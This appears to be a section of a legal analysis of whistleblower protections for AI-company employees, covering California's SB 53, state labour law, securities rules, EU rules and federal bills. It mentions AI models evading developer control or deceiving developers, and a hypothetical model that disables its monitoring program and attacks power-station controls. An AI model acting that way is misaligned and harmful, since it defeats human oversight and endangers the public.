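| | Who receives a report | Anonymous? | Who can overrule management | Figures on use or outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance or the Integrity Line | Yes | The board's safety committee, if Compliance sends it the concern | None known |
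| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the scaling policy | Yes, through NAVEX | The board, which under the 2024 policy heard complaints about the officer | None known |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not published | Not published, but SB 53 requires an anonymous channel at large developers | Not published | None known |

### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or is stolen, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

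A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies for protection. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably did not, and neither would a recruiter who came across an alarming memo. The act does not mention contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had narrowed eligibility in late amendments.

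OpenAI lets anyone use its anonymous channel, which AIWI took as a sign that the company regards all its employees as covered. That reading is generous, because a company can open its hotline to everyone without conceding that everyone could sue under SB 53.

### Which dangers and recipients count

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

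- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover most of the military uses that staff protested in 2026. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

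The other ground for a report is a violation of the act's transparency rules, and no minimum number of deaths applies to it. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. An employee can therefore report that the company skipped a test its framework required, even if nobody was likely to get hurt.

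Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. They are right about warnings of danger but overlook the second ground for protection, which could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. As far as anyone knows, the break-in did far less than $1 billion of damage, so an employee who had foreseen it might have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. But if the company's framework required monitoring of its agents that the company was not doing, the employee could have reported that failure.

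SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish an employee for such a disclosure or use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although the act has that office receive reports of critical safety incidents. An employee who reported there would have to rely on an older, more general law for protection.

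### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. They must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. AIWI found neither timetable in OpenAI's policy, though it acknowledged that the company might follow both without writing them down.

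Companies must tell covered employees about these rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the requirement as both a workplace notice and a yearly written notice to all employees. The act requires only one of the two, and only for covered employees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still counted the secure channel and the notices among the law's advances.

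SB 53 does not require companies to publish how often staff use their internal reporting channels. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals for the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, which should give outsiders their first official figures. The individual reports remain exempt from public records requests.

Under SB 53, an employee can sue if the company retaliates. Suppose a tester warns her manager about a model and loses her job a month later, supposedly for missing deadlines. She first has to show that the warning more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her over the deadlines anyway. Until the case ends, a judge can order temporary relief, such as giving her the job back, and must consider the chilling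 effect on her colleagues when deciding. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers. SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation. Its penalties of up to $1 million are for breaches of the transparency rules, and only the attorney general can seek them.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. SB 53's rule on proof would make that easier, but it covers only warnings about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, and from what is public, her objections concerned neither.

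Employees outside SB 53's narrow definition can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which the act expressly preserves. Smith (2026), in a guide to the section, explains that it applies to almost every employer in the state and protects reports about violations of almost any law, if the employee reasonably believes the conduct is illegal. An employer that violates the section owes damages and a $10,000 civil penalty, and may have to pay the employee's legal fees, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

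The California Supreme Court made these claims easier to win in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) summarises the ruling as meaning that an employee need only produce evidence that retaliation contributed to the dismissal to make an initial case. SB 53 uses almost the same rule on proof, so *Lawson* is probably the best available guide to how a court would apply it. The older section still requires an employee to point to something illegal, which is the gap criticised in the 2024 open letter.

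### Securities, labour and political activity

The SEC rule behind the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts also forbids threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reports to the agency. The rule does not by itself protect someone who complains only to a manager. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC.

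A different statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor. Anthropic's staff should therefore have gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. An employee who believed the prospectus misdescribed the company's safety work could rely on that protection.

Federal labour law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A letter from a hundred engineers is collective action, but its subject also matters. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a broadcaster fire technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes without mentioning their dispute over working conditions. A staff letter calling a model unsafe for the public resembles that leaflet, so the law is less likely to cover it than a letter demanding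 protection for colleagues who raise concerns. The law also excludes supervisors, so it probably does not protect many of the best-known critics, because they ran teams.

California gives individuals more freedom to take part in politics. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to threaten to fire employees over them. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court interpreted "political activities" to include promoting a cause as well as a candidate. A donation to a super PAC clearly qualifies, and a post urging people to support an AI bill very likely does. It is less clear whether a post that merely calls an employer reckless qualifies, and neither section permits anyone to reveal company secrets.

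The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* also lists section 96(k), under which the state can pursue lost wages for employees punished for lawful conduct outside working hours. A California appeals court held in 2003 that the section only gave the state a way to enforce existing rights, so it does not by itself give employees a general right to post on their own time.

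### The European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 that includes breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. An employee who reports a failure to do so is protected without having to show that 50 people might die. The European Commission opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the Act in November 2025.

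The directive also protects a wider range of people and lets them report to a wider range of recipients. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries lists job applicants, former employees, suppliers and shareholders among those who can report. It says the law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society groups if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if the person reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Google DeepMind's London staff come under separate British law, which protects some reports of danger to health and safety.

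### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect employees, contractors and former staff anywhere in the United States who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. People could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager.

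Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would file a complaint with the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. The bill is broad, but like SB 53, it would not protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators.

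Sayidali and colleagues called it the strongest proposal before Congress but said it still had gaps. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for such laws. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. By early December there was no public sign that either version had become law.

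Congress could also weaken SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled by the end of the month. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress does not appear to have passed an override since.

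A federal law that replaced state rules on testing and reporting might leave SB 53's ban on retaliation in force, but employees would have fewer state violations to report. A broader law could also remove the ban, which would leave safety staff worse off unless Congress passed its own protections at the same time.

### Speaking around a share offering

US securities law restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares to the public. The company generally may not offer the shares before it files its registration documents with the SEC, and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Between filing and the SEC's approval, most written offers must take the form of a prospectus. These rules are meant to ensure that investors rely on a document for which the company is legally liable rather than on a flattering interview. When *Playboy* published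 an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 offering, Google had to add the text to its prospectus.

These rules bind the company and people acting on its behalf, and they allow the ordinary factual information it already publishes. A researcher's personal post about extinction is hardly an attempt to sell shares. But lawyers can't control how the SEC or a future plaintiff will read a post, so the easiest advice is for all staff to say nothing. Investors can also sue over a misleading prospectus. If the prospectus confidently described the company's safety plans while the head of alignment science wrote publicly that there was no plan, that post would be useful evidence. The company could respond by discouraging such posts or by making the prospectus more candid.

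After the listing, Regulation FD bars senior officials from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else. It rarely affects researchers, and it exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep them confidential. Staff who know about an unannounced model or incident must also not trade on that information.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has used these rules to silence staff. Two months before its offering, Anthropic left its employees' alarming posts up. Amodei gave a television interview in the same month, and 11 days after the shares began trading he published his second essay on slowing down. But a private instruction to researchers to post less would be hard to detect from outside, and OpenAI has been preparing for its own offering.

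### One warning, four recipients

No court appears to have interpreted SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The account below is a plain reading of the act, except where it cites a ruling, and a judge could read the act differently.

Suppose Priya tests models for dangerous abilities at a large developer in San Francisco. She finds that a new model can switch off the program that monitors it and then break into the control systems of power stations. Her managers plan to keep using it inside the company anyway. Her job makes her a covered employee, and her results give her reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, so whether the law protects her now depends on whom she tells.

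If a covered employee reports her results to her manager, SB 53 protects her because the manager has authority over her. If the manager does nothing, she can take the same results to the attorney general's hotline without asking anyone's permission. Telling a friend on another team would not be protected unless the friend was also a covered employee and had the power to investigate or correct the problem.

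If she posts her results on X, she loses that protection, because the public is not on the list of recipients. She could argue that state and federal officials read X too. Two Boeing auditors tried a similar argument under Sarbanes-Oxley after talking to a newspaper, but in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court rejected it because Congress had not named the press as a recipient. California courts do not have to follow that ruling when interpreting a state law, but SB 53 also protects only disclosures to listed recipients.

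Evan Hubinger's post, which put the risk of extinction above 10%, would also have been hard to protect under SB 53, because it gave his opinion about AI in general and the law requires information about a specific danger from the developer's own activities. The law on political activity would probably have been his best legal protection, but only if a court saw the post as promoting a cause.

Telling METR would not be a protected disclosure either, since METR is a private organisation. If Priya said the same thing to a government tester at the US Department of Commerce, she would be telling a federal authority and SB 53 would apply. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which Lau and colleagues describe as a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators. However, a certified evaluator is still not one of the recipients in SB 53.

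Tomek Korbak's defence of his conversations with METR therefore rests mainly on OpenAI having assigned him to hold them, not on whistleblower law. An employee in his position who had also warned a manager about a catastrophic risk could claim that the company dismissed him for the warning. If he showed that the warning had played a part, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for talking to the evaluator. None of the three researchers has publicly made such a claim under SB 53.

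Leaking to a reporter is the riskiest choice. SB 53 would not protect the leak, *Tides* also weighs against protecting it, and OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. If Priya had gone to the attorney general first, that report would remain protected, but the company could cite the leak as its independent reason for dismissing her. A colleague with the same job in Dublin might lawfully be able to take the story to a newspaper if it showed a breach of the AI Act and the danger was imminent.
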